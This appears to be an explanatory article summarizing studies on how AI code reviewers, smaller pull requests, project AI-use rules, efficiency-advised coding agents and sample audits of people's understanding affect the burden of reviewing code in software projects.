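With the AI reviewer, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, and each pull request had about 14% more review comments. Contributions from people jumped in the first month but later fell below the level in the comparison group, while contributions from automated accounts kept rising. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules, for example to update a project's dependencies, and were not AI agents.

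Contributors may have submitted more pull requests because they expected quick feedback from the AI reviewer. But maintainers weren't randomly assigned to use it, and some may have adopted it because they expected a busy period. Xu and colleagues also counted pull requests and comments rather than hours, so they can't show whether maintainers spent more time reviewing. Maintainers merged human-written pull requests slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them.

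Teams can also ask for smaller changes. In the same data, among pull requests that Copilot hadn't reviewed, one with half as many added lines was about 7% more likely to be merged at any given moment. Copilot's speed advantage was greater for small pull requests. However, splitting a change in two gives the team two changes to review and can hide a flaw. If one pull request adds code that fetches an invoice and another connects it to the website, each reviewer may assume that the other pull request checks who owns the invoice.

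Some projects make contributors do more of the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found rules about AI in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those rules, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement, and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. Protecting reviewers may make it harder for newcomers to join. The paper also cites research on 294 repositories in which one-time contributors' merge rate was about 18% lower than expected without pressure from AI-generated contributions.

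Tran and colleagues at Google tried to improve code before it reached a reviewer. They had a coding agent rewrite 50 C++ functions, with or without advice about common inefficiencies. Specific advice reduced the average number of warnings per function from 1.26 to 1.12. It also raised the efficiency score from 0.294 to 0.385, but the new functions were still less efficient than the originals, because a score of 0.5 meant equal efficiency. The test didn't measure whether the advice saved reviewers time.

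Bodkin and colleagues propose checking people's understanding of AI-written work instead of making them read all of it. In their plan for AI companies, independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

Auditing a sample can reveal a widespread problem without much work. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. The method would be less useful for finding one dangerous change among thousands, and it has not been tested at a company.
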